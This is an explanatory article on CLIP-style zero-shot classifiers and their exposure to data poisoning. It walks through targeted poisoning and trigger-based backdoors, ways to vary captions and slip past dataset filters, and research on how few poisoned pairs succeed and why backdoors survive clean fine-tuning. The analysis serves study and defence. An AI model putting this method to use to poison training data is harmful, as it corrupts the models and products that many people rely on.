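# Zero-shot image classification with CLIP-style encoders and its exposure to data poisoning

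## How CLIP classifies images from text prompts, and what data poisoning means

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, is a method for training a model to match images with text. It trains two neural networks together on images from the web and their captions. A user can then type the names of some categories, and the model will sort pictures into them without labelled examples for that task. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Google, Meta and others have since built larger models in the same way, and engineers use them in image search, image generators and chatbots that accept pictures.

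In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds false examples to a model's training data, or alters examples already there, so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. This is a concern for CLIP-style models because they learn from hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs, people look at very few of those pairs, and anyone can put a captioned image on the web. The seriousness of the risk is harder to judge because the evidence ranges from small laboratory models to surveys of real web data. Understanding that evidence requires knowing how a caption in the training data can later change the label a model gives an image.

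### Two encoders and a shared space

Before CLIP, an image classifier usually had a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million labelled training photographs. A network trained on it has one output per class, so adding a class means collecting more labelled pictures and training again. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it with captions instead of labels. They gathered 400 million image-caption pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

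CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. For the image encoder, Radford and colleagues tried both a ResNet, the convolutional network then common in computer vision, and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its base version has 63 million parameters and accepts at most 76 word fragments, so captions have to be short.

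The two encoders share no weights, and their raw outputs can differ in size. A final linear layer on each side converts the output to an embedding of a common size, often 512 numbers. The model then rescales every embedding to length 1, so embeddings differ only in their direction in a space that images and texts share. The natural way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

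At the start of training, the encoders map images and text to arbitrary directions, so a photograph of a dog is no closer to the word "dog" than to "parliament". The encoders learn which images match which words entirely from the captions paired with the training images.

### One training step

OpenAI's team first tried predicting a caption's words from its image. A Transformer trained this way took three times as long to learn to recognise ImageNet classes as a much simpler model that predicted only which words appeared, not their order. The team then replaced word prediction with the easier task of deciding which caption in a group belongs to which image, and efficiency improved another fourfold. This method, called contrastive training, raises the similarity of matched image-caption pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones.

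In each training step, the computer draws a batch of N image-caption pairs from the dataset, encodes the images and captions, and fills in an N by N table of cosine similarities, with a row for each image and a column for each caption. The N entries on the diagonal belong to the true pairs. The other N² - N entries combine an image with another image's caption, and training treats them all as mismatches, even though the caption occasionally fits the image well. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries.

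Write $v_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $t_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, and $s$ for a positive scaling factor. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\,v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\,s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\,v_j\cdot t_i}}\right]
$$

The first fraction is the probability of the correct caption for image $i$. It is computed with softmax, which turns a row of similarities between image $i$ and all N captions into probabilities that sum to one. The second fraction is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$, computed the same way from a column of similarities between caption $i$ and all N images. The negative logarithm of each fraction is a cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the right answer gets nearly all the probability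 and large when it gets little. The loss is called symmetric cross-entropy because it averages the two directions. A model that assigns equal probability to 32,768 candidates has a loss of log 32,768, or about 10.4.

The factor $s$ is the inverse of the temperature. Cosine similarities range from -1 to 1, so with $s$ equal to 1, the right caption would get a probability of only about 0.02% even if the image had similarity 1 to it and -1 to all 32,767 others. With $s$ equal to 100, a lead of 0.2 over every other caption gives a probability above 99.9%. Radford and colleagues trained the temperature along with the other parameters, starting it at 0.07, which corresponds to $s$ of about 14. They capped $s$ at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

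Gradient descent on the row term moves the image embedding $v_i$ towards the embedding of its own caption and away from the average of all caption embeddings in the batch, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns them. A wrong caption therefore has a strong effect if it already scores high and almost none if it scores low. The column term moves caption embeddings in the same way, and each training step updates both encoders.

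This training step works the same way whether a caption is true or false. If a photograph of a beagle is captioned "a fresh loaf of bread", the step moves the photograph's embedding towards that of the caption. Many correctly captioned beagle photographs normally outweigh the mistake, but an attacker hopes to make its effect persist.

Training made 32 passes through the full dataset, or roughly 390,000 such steps. The largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. Few outside groups can repeat such a run many times, which is one reason so much poisoning research uses smaller models or starts from released ones.

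### Classifying with no labelled examples

Once trained, the model can score how well any text fits any image. Classification reuses that ability directly:

1. For each class, write a prompt, a short text such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Run every prompt through the text encoder and keep the resulting embeddings.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt, multiply by $s$, apply softmax, and choose the class with the highest probability.

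Suppose the photograph of the beagle has a similarity of 0.28 to the prompt "a photo of a dog", 0.24 to "a photo of a wolf" and 0.20 to "a photo of a loaf of bread". With $s$ at 100, the scores are 28, 24 and 20. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if dog has a weight of 1, wolf has a weight of $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, and bread has a weight of $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003. Dividing each weight by the total gives 98.2% for dog, 1.8% for wolf and 0.03% for bread. Without multiplying by $s$, the same similarities would give about 35%, 33% and 32%.

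A confident answer can therefore depend on a small difference in angle. If training had gone slightly differently and this photograph's similarity to the bread prompt were 0.30 rather than 0.20, the model would answer "bread" with a probability of 88%. The probabilities also compare only the listed prompts, so the same three would still add up to 100% even for a picture of a bicycle.

CLIP's zero-shot procedure can also be described as a linear classifier whose weights come from text. A linear classifier multiplies an image's features by a list of weights for each class, adds up the results (perhaps with a constant) and picks the class with the highest total. Those weights ordinarily come from training on labelled images. In CLIP, the image embedding supplies the features and each prompt's embedding supplies the weights for its class, with no constant. Radford and colleagues call the text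 encoder a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output serves as the weights of another. More recently, *Generative Models* (2026) similarly uses the phrase "static classification weights", and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) treats the text embeddings as "class prototypes", one representative point per class.

The text encoder computes the weights only once per list of classes. After that, each new image needs only one pass through the image encoder. Replacing the list takes seconds and requires no training. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step can also be seen as practice on a made-up classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

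It also means that someone may choose the classes long after the training data was fixed, which changes an attacker's options.

The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled images. This matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of them. The previous comparable zero-shot attempt, from 2017, reached 11.5%, though with far less data and computing power. CLIP did poorly on more specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph node tissue, recognising German traffic signs and counting objects.

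Zero-shot CLIP can be compared with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on top of the frozen image encoder. The probe uses the same image embeddings but learns its weights from labelled examples and doesn't need the text encoder. Averaged over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP did about as well as a linear probe trained on four labelled examples per class. On ImageNet, it matched one trained on sixteen per class. Linear probes trained on all the available labels did better than zero-shot CLIP, by 10% to 25% on most datasets.

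Zero-shot accuracy depends on how well the two encoders are aligned, while linear-probe accuracy depends only on the image encoder, so one can fall while the other rises. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 combinations of large and small encoders on two public datasets of about 3 million and 12 million pairs. For most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder past a certain point lowered zero-shot performance, while linear-probe performance kept rising or levelled off. The distinction also applies to poisoning, because a fault may lie in the image encoder, the text encoder, or the alignment between them.

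### Why the wording of a prompt matters

A class name by itself makes a poor prompt because it can be ambiguous. ImageNet uses "crane" for both a machine and a bird, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog, but the text encoder can't determine the intended meaning from the word alone. A single word is also unlike the captions CLIP trained on, which are mostly phrases or sentences.

Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." fixed part of this and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points compared with using the label alone. Templates suited to the task helped further, such as adding "a type of pet" for the pet dataset or using "a satellite photo of a {label}." for satellite images.

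They also combined many templates. For ImageNet they wrote 80, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", ran all 80 versions of each class name through the text encoder, and averaged the embeddings into one vector per class. This prompt ensembling added another 3.5 points, for a total gain of nearly 5. Across 36 datasets, both techniques together also added almost 5 points on average, about as much as using a model with four times the compute. Because the averaging is done before any image is classified, the extra templates add no computation per image.

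Most published zero-shot accuracy figures use some such prompt ensemble. Two figures for the same weights can therefore differ by several points because of the prompts alone, which matters when a study reports that an attack or a defence lowered a model's accuracy by a point or two.

### The encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

The procedure has hardly changed since 2021, but the datasets are much larger and training now often includes extra tasks. Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 is probably the most widely used successor. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on a Google dataset of 10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages. The model also learns to write captions and to fill in hidden parts of images.

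SigLIP models also replace CLIP's loss. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sharing Work?*, who extend SigLIP 2 to video and sound, write the replacement as

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(y_{ij}\,(s\,v_i\cdot t_j+b)\big)
$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and -1 for a mismatch, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the image and caption belong together. Unlike CLIP's loss, it does not divide probability among the captions in a batch. Both losses count a listed pair as a match, so a false caption affects training in the same direction under either one.

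Meta has two recent model families. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stays close to the original design and mainly changes the data, which comes from the web in more than 300 languages. Adding the non-English data raised the larger model's accuracy on English-labelled ImageNet from 80.5% to 81.3%. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained *Perception Encoder* on 5.4 billion image-text pairs in batches of 131,000, then briefly on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. Google DeepMind's newer *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to match text to individual regions of an image. The table compares the best zero-shot figure for each with those for OpenAI's original and the leading open model of September 2022. Beaumont (2022) announced that open model in *Large Scale OpenCLIP* for LAION, a group that publishes open datasets.

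| Model | Year | Training data | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million pairs | 76.2% |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | 2022 | about 2 billion pairs | 78.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 10 billion images | 85.0% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 2025 | worldwide web pairs | 81.3% |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | 5.4 billion pairs | 85.4% |
| TIPSv2 | 2026 | 116 million images | 80.7% |

The newest model in the table does not have the highest score, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to their aim of building a general-purpose encoder. ImageNet is no longer a good measure of progress among the top models. Three older models trained on private data had already reached 85.7% to 86.3%, although Bolya and colleagues suspect that the private dataset suited ImageNet unusually well. Harder tests show more progress. On ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects at odd angles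 and in odd places, a large version of the original CLIP scores 69.9% and Perception Encoder scores 88.2%.

Classification is now a minor use of these encoders. Char and colleagues list image generation, video understanding and image segmentation among the systems that build on CLIP, and the most prominent use is probably in multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures. LLaVA-1.5, an influential open example tested in *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026), feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder through a small two-layer network into a language model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such combinations from 70 encoders and three language models. They trained the connecting layer, then that layer together with the language model, but left the encoder unchanged, so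 a system built this way retains whatever the encoder learned from its captions.

This arrangement may become less common. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still start from a pretrained encoder, commonly SigLIP 2. But Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, has an image encoder trained from scratch together with its language model, and some other systems have no separate encoder. In the paper's controlled experiments, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute. If developers follow that result, fewer chatbots will inherit a CLIP-style encoder. Those chatbots would still learn from images and captions, though in the experiments another model had rewritten the web captions for the joint training stage, which removes some of what the original author wrote.

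Search is the other large application. Because images and texts share the same space, a search engine can embed a collection once and then look for the entries nearest to a query. Beaumont notes that this is possible even with billions of items. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's version on at least 10 billion image-text pairs from public Facebook and Instagram posts and tested it on retrieval tasks at production scale.

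The encoders also work as filters. The safety checker released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 embeds each generated image with a CLIP encoder and blocks it if the embedding is too close to any of a fixed set of unwanted concepts. Other filters select training data. Chuang and colleagues note that LAION selected its image-text pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, and Mishra and colleagues scored theirs with an earlier MetaCLIP model, using a cosine similarity of 0.25 as the threshold. Because encoders are used to select training data for later encoders, a fault in a filtering model could affect models that never trained on the faulty data.

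### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

A poisoned pair is an image-caption pair that an attacker has added to the training data or altered there. The attacker does not change the training program, which computes the loss on the pair as it would on any other. Poisoning differs from the better-known adversarial example, in which someone makes small changes to an image after training until the model gets it wrong, without changing the model. Some attackers aim only to make a model worse in general, but the research on CLIP concentrates on two more specific aims.

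In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. To have the beagle photograph from earlier labelled as bread, the attacker puts copies of it, perhaps cropped or slightly brightened, on web pages with captions such as "a fresh loaf of bread on a kitchen table" and "sourdough bread from the bakery". If enough of these copies end up in the training set with their captions, training moves the photograph's embedding towards those of texts about bread. In the worked example, its similarity to the bread prompt has to rise from 0.20 to just above the dog prompt's 0.28. The model should still classify other beagle photographs as dogs. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after training, because the model already misclassifies the existing photograph.

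A backdoor is broader because the attacker wants any image that carries a trigger, a pattern chosen in advance, to receive the target label. For example, the attacker might collect a few hundred unrelated pictures of cars, kitchens and mountains, paste a small yellow square into one corner of each, and caption them all as bananas. The pictures share only the square, so the easiest way for training to fit the captions is to connect the square with bananas. The trained model still labels a picture of a bus correctly, but it labels the same picture as a banana if the square is added. The attacker can use this on images that did not exist at the time of training, but somebody has to put the trigger on them, either by editing the file or by sticking a label on a real object.

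An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning web data that someone else collects for training. An attacker can also download a checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained model), continue training it on poisoned examples, and offer the result to others. The resulting models may behave alike, but the attacks require quite different capabilities. The first attacker influences a tiny part of the dataset, while the second controls the whole training run and has to persuade people to use the model.

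Three numbers describe how an attack went.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the total number of training pairs. It is easy to misread because the same number of poisoned pairs can give very different rates. Three hundred poisoned pairs make up 0.01% of a dataset of 3 million pairs, but 0.000075% of one the size of CLIP's. Only experiments can show whether an attack on a larger dataset needs the same number of poisoned pairs or the same share, so results cannot simply be scaled with the size of the dataset.

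Attack success rate means different things for backdoors and targeted poisoning. For a backdoor, it is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. If a tester pastes the yellow square onto 10,000 pictures of things other than bananas, and the model labels 9,000 of them as bananas, the rate is 90%. A clean model choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would label very few of them as bananas, around one in a thousand if its errors were spread evenly. Each targeted attack involves only one image, so the rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If a tester chooses a wrong label for each of 20 images, and the model gives 12 of them the intended label, the rate is 60%. A backdoor with that rate works on most triggered pictures in a single model, while each targeted attack either succeeds completely or fails. Both rates also depend on the classes and prompts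 the tester chose, since the target label only has to score higher than the others on the list.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary images without a trigger. Attackers want to leave it unchanged because developers check it first. This is easy with targeted poisoning. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so even if the poisoned photograph were one of them, its wrong label would lower the score by 0.002 percentage points. A backdoor is just as hard to find by measuring clean accuracy, since none of the test images would normally contain the trigger.

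## Where an attacker can act: reasoning from the design

CLIP's design suggests which attacks should be easy and which hard, before anyone trains a poisoned model. Ordinary supervised classifiers are the natural comparison, because researchers had studied how to poison them for years before CLIP appeared.

### Compared with a supervised classifier

In a supervised dataset such as ImageNet, every image has one of 1,000 labels, so a poisoner can only move an image from one listed class to another. A caption can be any text, so an attacker can tie an image to a brand, a named person or a category that nobody had thought of when the dataset was compiled. But captions give an attacker less direct control than labels, which specify the exact class to predict. Training on a caption only places the image near some text, so an attacker who wants the answer "bread" has to write captions whose embeddings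 will lie near whatever bread prompt somebody uses later.

CLIP-style training also omits human review. People looked at the images when they labelled ImageNet, at an estimated cost of several million dollars. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), the first study of these attacks on CLIP-style models, points out that web pairs reach the training program without this check. Developers do run automatic filters, such as duplicate removal, but they designed them to catch noisy data rather than deliberate attacks. An attacker can get past an exact-duplicate filter by adding faint random noise to each copy of an image or changing a few words in the caption. A filter that scores how well image and caption match is probably a bigger obstacle. The beagle photograph had a similarity of 0.20 to the bread prompt, and a similar score for its false caption would fall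 below the 0.25 threshold that Meta used for one of its datasets.

The size of CLIP's training set makes it harder to poison. Earlier attacks on supervised models had to poison about 1% of the training data. Carlini and Terzis put that at a million images for CLIP's dataset, which they call unrealistic, so they assumed an attacker who could place 100 to 10,000 times fewer. The lack of review matters much less if an attack needs a million images than if it needs a few hundred.

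The third difference is that CLIP's users name the classes only when they use the model. Suppose poisoning raises the beagle photograph's similarity to the wolf prompt from 0.24 to 0.30, just above its similarity of 0.28 to the dog prompt. The model then assigns "wolf" a probability of about 88%, though the angle between the image and the wolf prompt has shrunk by less than four degrees. But if the user's list doesn't include wolf, the same poisoned model labels the image "dog" with near certainty, and the attack has no effect. Neither the attacker nor a developer who wants to test the model can know in advance which classes users will name.

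Finally, one encoder serves many tasks, from search to chatbots, so a poisoned encoder could affect every system built on it. A supervised classifier with a poisoned class mostly harms the people who use that classifier. Many systems built on a CLIP-style encoder keep only the image encoder, so the attack carries over to them only if the poisoning changed the image encoder.

### The pull of a single caption

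The loss function shows what a false caption does. Take image $i$ and its row in the table of similarities. Without the constant $1/2N$, the row's contribution to the loss expands to

$$
\ell_i=-s\,v_i\cdot t_i+\log\sum_{j}e^{\,s\,v_i\cdot t_j}
$$

*Mind the Gap* (2022) calls this half of the loss image-to-text classification. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that the model currently assigns to caption $j$ for image $i$, and treat $v_i$ as a free vector, ignoring the step that rescales it to length 1. Differentiating the first part gives $-s\,t_i$. Differentiating the logarithm gives $s$ times the sum of all the caption embeddings, each weighted by its probability. Together,

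$$
\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial v_i}=-s\Big(t_i-\sum_{j}p_{ij}\,t_j\Big)=-s\,(1-p_{ii})\Big(t_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ii}}\,t_j\Big)
$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pulls the image towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of the other captions, as described earlier. The formula also gives the strength of that pull.

The factor $1-p_{ii}$ is large when the model gives the listed caption a low probability, so it tends to give false captions more weight than correct ones. Suppose a batch's only captions are the dog, wolf and bread prompts, and the beagle keeps its original similarities. If the beagle's listed caption is the dog one, $p_{ii}$ is 0.982 and the factor is 0.018, so the pair barely changes the model. If the listed caption is the bread one, the factor is 0.9997, about 55 times larger, and the pair gets nearly the full step.

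The damage is limited because training changes the encoder's weights, which all images share. A change that moves one beagle photograph towards bread also tends to move other beagle photographs, and training on their captions then counteracts it. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) base a defence on this in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that clean pairs from one category have similar gradients, so their effects add up and quickly bring the category's images and captions together. A poisoned pair's gradient does not line up with those of the clean pairs, so its image and caption approach each other more slowly early in training. This would delay the poisoning but not necessarily prevent it, because once the model fits the clean pairs well, their factors $1-p_{ii}$ shrink, and the pairs it still gets wrong account for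 more of each step.

### A trigger absent from the clean data

A backdoor avoids most of that resistance. In the earlier example, unrelated pictures with a yellow square had banana captions. Training could fit a poisoned car picture by moving cars in general towards bananas, but thousands of correctly captioned cars would oppose that change. It could also memorise every poisoned picture, but that would take a separate adjustment for each. Connecting the square with bananas fits all of them at once, and if the square occurs nowhere else in the data, no clean pair contradicts the connection. Some opposition remains when a batch includes other banana captions, because training counts them as mismatches for the triggered picture. Real photographs of bananas face the same opposition, and the model still learns to match them with banana captions.

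A known result about the loss makes this more precise. As Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, the similarity function that minimises CLIP's loss is, once multiplied by $s$,

$$
\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}
$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of image $x$ and text $y$ occurring as a pair, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities of each on its own. The fraction measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if captions were assigned at random. Suppose one caption in 10,000 is about bananas, and every image with the yellow square has such a caption. Banana captions are then 10,000 times as common among those images as in the whole dataset, and the logarithm is 9.2. The frequency of the square cancels out, so in a dataset of 400 million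 pairs the figure is practically the same for 30 triggered images as for 3,000. If the square also appears on nine innocent pictures for every poisoned one, the fraction falls to 1,000 and the logarithm to 6.9, which weakens the link but does not remove it.

So rarity alone does not protect a model that reaches the optimum. Real models don't reach it, because the result assumes unlimited data, an infinitely large batch and encoders that can represent any similarity function. In CLIP's training run, 300 poisoned pairs would have appeared 9,600 times over 32 passes, out of 12.8 billion presentations of pairs. Theory doesn't establish whether that is often enough for the attack to work.

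Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, reach a similar conclusion for ordinary classifiers with two classes. Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose clean inputs all have the value zero for some feature, so clean data put no constraint on that feature's weight. If an attacker adds falsely labeled examples with a trigger that makes the feature nonzero, training can make the weight large enough to outweigh the other features, and the classifier still gets every clean example right. Manoj and Blum prove that the number of poisoned examples sufficient for this depends on the complexity of the family of classifiers and on the failure rate the attacker will accept, but not on the amount of clean data. The poisoned share needed therefore shrinks as the clean data grow. If the inputs have many more dimensions than the clean data use, even a random pattern works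 as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to see the data.

They also show that some learning problems have no such spare capacity and therefore allow no backdoor. CLIP seems unlikely to be one of them, but the theorem doesn't cover CLIP, which has no fixed classes and doesn't fit its training data perfectly. For a network with many millions of parameters, the complexity term is also too large to give a useful count of poisoned pairs.

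A theoretical result in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) sounds more reassuring. It covers contrastive training with linear encoders on data in which some pairs are wrong. As long as a fixed share of the pairs is right, the encoders recover the true features, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. Halving the share of correct pairs only doubles the bound on the error. In a small test, the researchers matched images of handwritten digits with images of clothing by class, then deleted and added links at random. The model still matched 68% of test images correctly when about half the links were wrong, but only 16% when nearly four in five were wrong, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

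That result helps to explain why web captions work, but the proof assumes that the two halves of a wrong pair are independent of each other. An attacker's pairs all make the same error, so their effects add up instead of averaging out as random errors do. Tolerance of noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to poisoning. The linear model does suggest one source of protection that the formula for the ideal similarity leaves out. Linear encoders keep only the strongest associations that fit in the embedding, and under the simplified loss in the proof, an association's strength grows with its frequency, so a very rare one may be lost. However, CLIP's real loss gives extra weight to pairs that the model fits badly, which helps the attacker.

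Adding written words to an image can change CLIP's answer without any access to the training data, and this attack is easy to confuse with poisoning. CLIP learns to read to some extent because web captions often repeat words visible in the picture. If someone places a sheet of paper with the word "bread" next to the beagle, a clean model may answer "bread". This attack depends on the meaning of the word, whereas a backdoor trigger can be an arbitrary shape with no meaning until poisoning links it to a target. A test of a trigger that contains writing therefore has to include a clean model for comparison.

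### Which encoder absorbs a poisoned pair

The gradient above is for the image embedding, but the same training step also moves the caption embedding towards the image embedding. Carlini and Terzis identify this as the main way poisoning CLIP is harder than poisoning a supervised classifier. Training can raise the similarity of a false pair by changing the image encoder, the text encoder, or both, and the loss alone does not determine which.

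The attacker usually needs training to change the image encoder, so that the photograph's embedding moves towards the false caption's. Suppose twenty copies of the beagle photograph all have the caption "a fresh loaf of bread on a kitchen table". Training can lower the loss on these pairs by changing the text encoder instead, which moves the caption's embedding towards those of dog pictures and leaves the photograph's where it was. The model will then still label the beagle a dog, unless the embedding of the prompt "a photo of a loaf of bread" happens to move with the caption's.

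Carlini and Terzis solve this by varying the captions. If the twenty copies have twenty different captions about bread, the text encoder would have to move twenty embeddings, many of them held in place by genuine bread pictures, while the image encoder has to move only one. The gradient formula gives a second reason to vary the captions. Each caption pulls the photograph's embedding towards its own, and the pulls from details that differ, such as the kitchen, the bakery or the picnic, partly cancel over many steps. The pull towards bread remains because all the captions are about bread, as the user's eventual prompt will be.

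To get such captions, the attacker can search a public dataset for every caption that contains the target word. Most of the results fit well enough, though a search for "basketball" also finds a caption about a hoop with no net on the side of a rural home. An attacker who knows the usual prompts can instead copy the 80 templates that Radford and colleagues published for ImageNet, which puts the poisoned image close to the text that the classifier will use. In a backdoor attack, the attacker varies the images as well as the captions.

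The argument is plausible but informal, since it assumes that training will find the smaller change. Some evidence points towards the text encoder. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly CLIP models memorise individual image-caption pairs. They compared a model trained on a pair with one trained without it, and measured how much closer together the first model placed that image and caption, after allowing for their similarity to unrelated texts and images. When they shuffled the captions of 500 pairs out of 5,000, the wrongly captioned pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the rest. When they measured the encoders separately, the text encoder contributed more to memorisation than the image encoder.

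They did not study an attack, and they trained on COCO, a dataset far smaller than CLIP's, in batches of 128. A shuffled pair is also a one-off error with one image and one caption, the case in which the text encoder can easily absorb the change. Training with five accurate captions per image instead of one lowered the average score from 0.438 to 0.423. The effect is small but in the direction Carlini and Terzis would expect if varied captions are harder for the text encoder to memorise. It doesn't show that the image encoder does the memorising instead. Researchers can test that directly by combining one encoder from a poisoned model with the other from a clean one.

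### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, on clean pairs. These pairs don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly teach the model to ignore it. But the weights that carry the backdoor also process ordinary images, so fine-tuning changes them too, and the backdoor may fade as a side effect.

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, give conditions under which it should not fade. Their attacker designs the trigger with the help of an existing CLIP model, so that triggered images cluster tightly and lie close to real images of the target class. Let $u$ be the vector from the average embedding of non-banana images to that of real banana images, and let $m$ be its length. Let $d$ be the vector from the average real banana image to the average triggered image. In the proof, clean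 training moves embeddings along $u$, because it separates bananas from everything else, and the backdoor objective moves them along $u+d$. The dot product of the two directions satisfies

$$
u\cdot(u+d)\;\ge\;m\,(m-\lVert d\rVert)
$$

so it is positive whenever triggered images are closer to the real bananas than the real bananas are to everything else. In that case, training the model to recognise bananas better also strengthens the backdoor, or at least doesn't oppose it.

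Training changes weights rather than embeddings, so the proof needs one more condition. Let $K$ measure how unevenly changes in the weights translate into changes in the embeddings, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. The gradients with respect to the weights cannot oppose each other if $m$ is greater than $K$ times the length of $d$. If $m$ is 0.5 and $d$ has length 0.1, this holds only for $K$ below 5. A further bound covers one step of clean fine-tuning with step size $\eta$:

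$$
L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}}\;\le\;-\eta\,(g_b\cdot g_c)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\eta^{2}\,\lVert g_c\rVert^{2}
$$

Here $L$ is the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works well; $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses; and $h$ limits how sharply the backdoor loss curves. If the gradients point partly in the same direction and the step is small enough, the backdoor loss cannot rise. If they are at right angles, the first term is zero and the bound no longer rules out a rise.

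The weakest point is the starting assumption that $u$ and $u+d$ can stand in for the gradients. Liang and colleagues do not derive them from CLIP's loss, whose actual gradient for an image depends on the captions in its batch. In arguing that triggered images will cluster, they treat the embeddings as freely movable, although an attacker can change only the trigger's pixels. The guarantee also holds only for a single small step inside a region where the loss is smooth, while real fine-tuning takes many steps and may leave that region. Finally, the attacker needs a trigger tuned on an existing model, and preferably control over training, so the theory is of little use for judging an attack that pastes a plain yellow square onto web images.

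The team also measured the gradients. For batches in which the triggered images had moved close enough to the target class, the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients averaged 0.035 and was positive in 75% of cases. For their earlier attack, BadCLIP, the average was about zero and 42% of cases were positive. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the alignment is slight. The new backdoor did survive fine-tuning in their experiments, but such weak alignment may not be the main reason. Clean data don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them puts little pressure on the model to unlearn the backdoor anyway.

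## Training from scratch on poisoned data

Theory does not establish how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs. Researchers can measure this directly by adding poisoned pairs to a dataset, training a model on it from scratch and testing the result. Such experiments come closest to a real attack on web data, because the attacker controls only the poisoned pairs. They also take a lot of computation. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU hours to train each model on 3 million pairs and about 600 GPU hours to train each model on 15 million.

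### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis poisoned two public datasets: Conceptual Captions, with 3 million captioned web images, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. They trained the ResNet-50 version of CLIP for 30 passes through the data, in batches of 1,024 pairs. For each targeted attack, they chose a random image and a random ImageNet class as the wrong label, then added between 1 and 512 copies of the image with captions about that class. They could test several attacks on one model without the attacks interfering with each other, so they needed only 32 models.

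The attack succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs among the 3 million. Training made 30 passes over the data, so the model was trained on a poisoned pair 90 times in about 88,000 steps, or roughly once every thousand steps. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, needed a poisoning rate a thousand times higher.

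On the larger dataset, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that a dataset five times as large isn't much harder to poison, although the attack succeeded only half as often at the same poisoning rate. If each figure rests on 32 trials, the difference between the success rates is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be chance.

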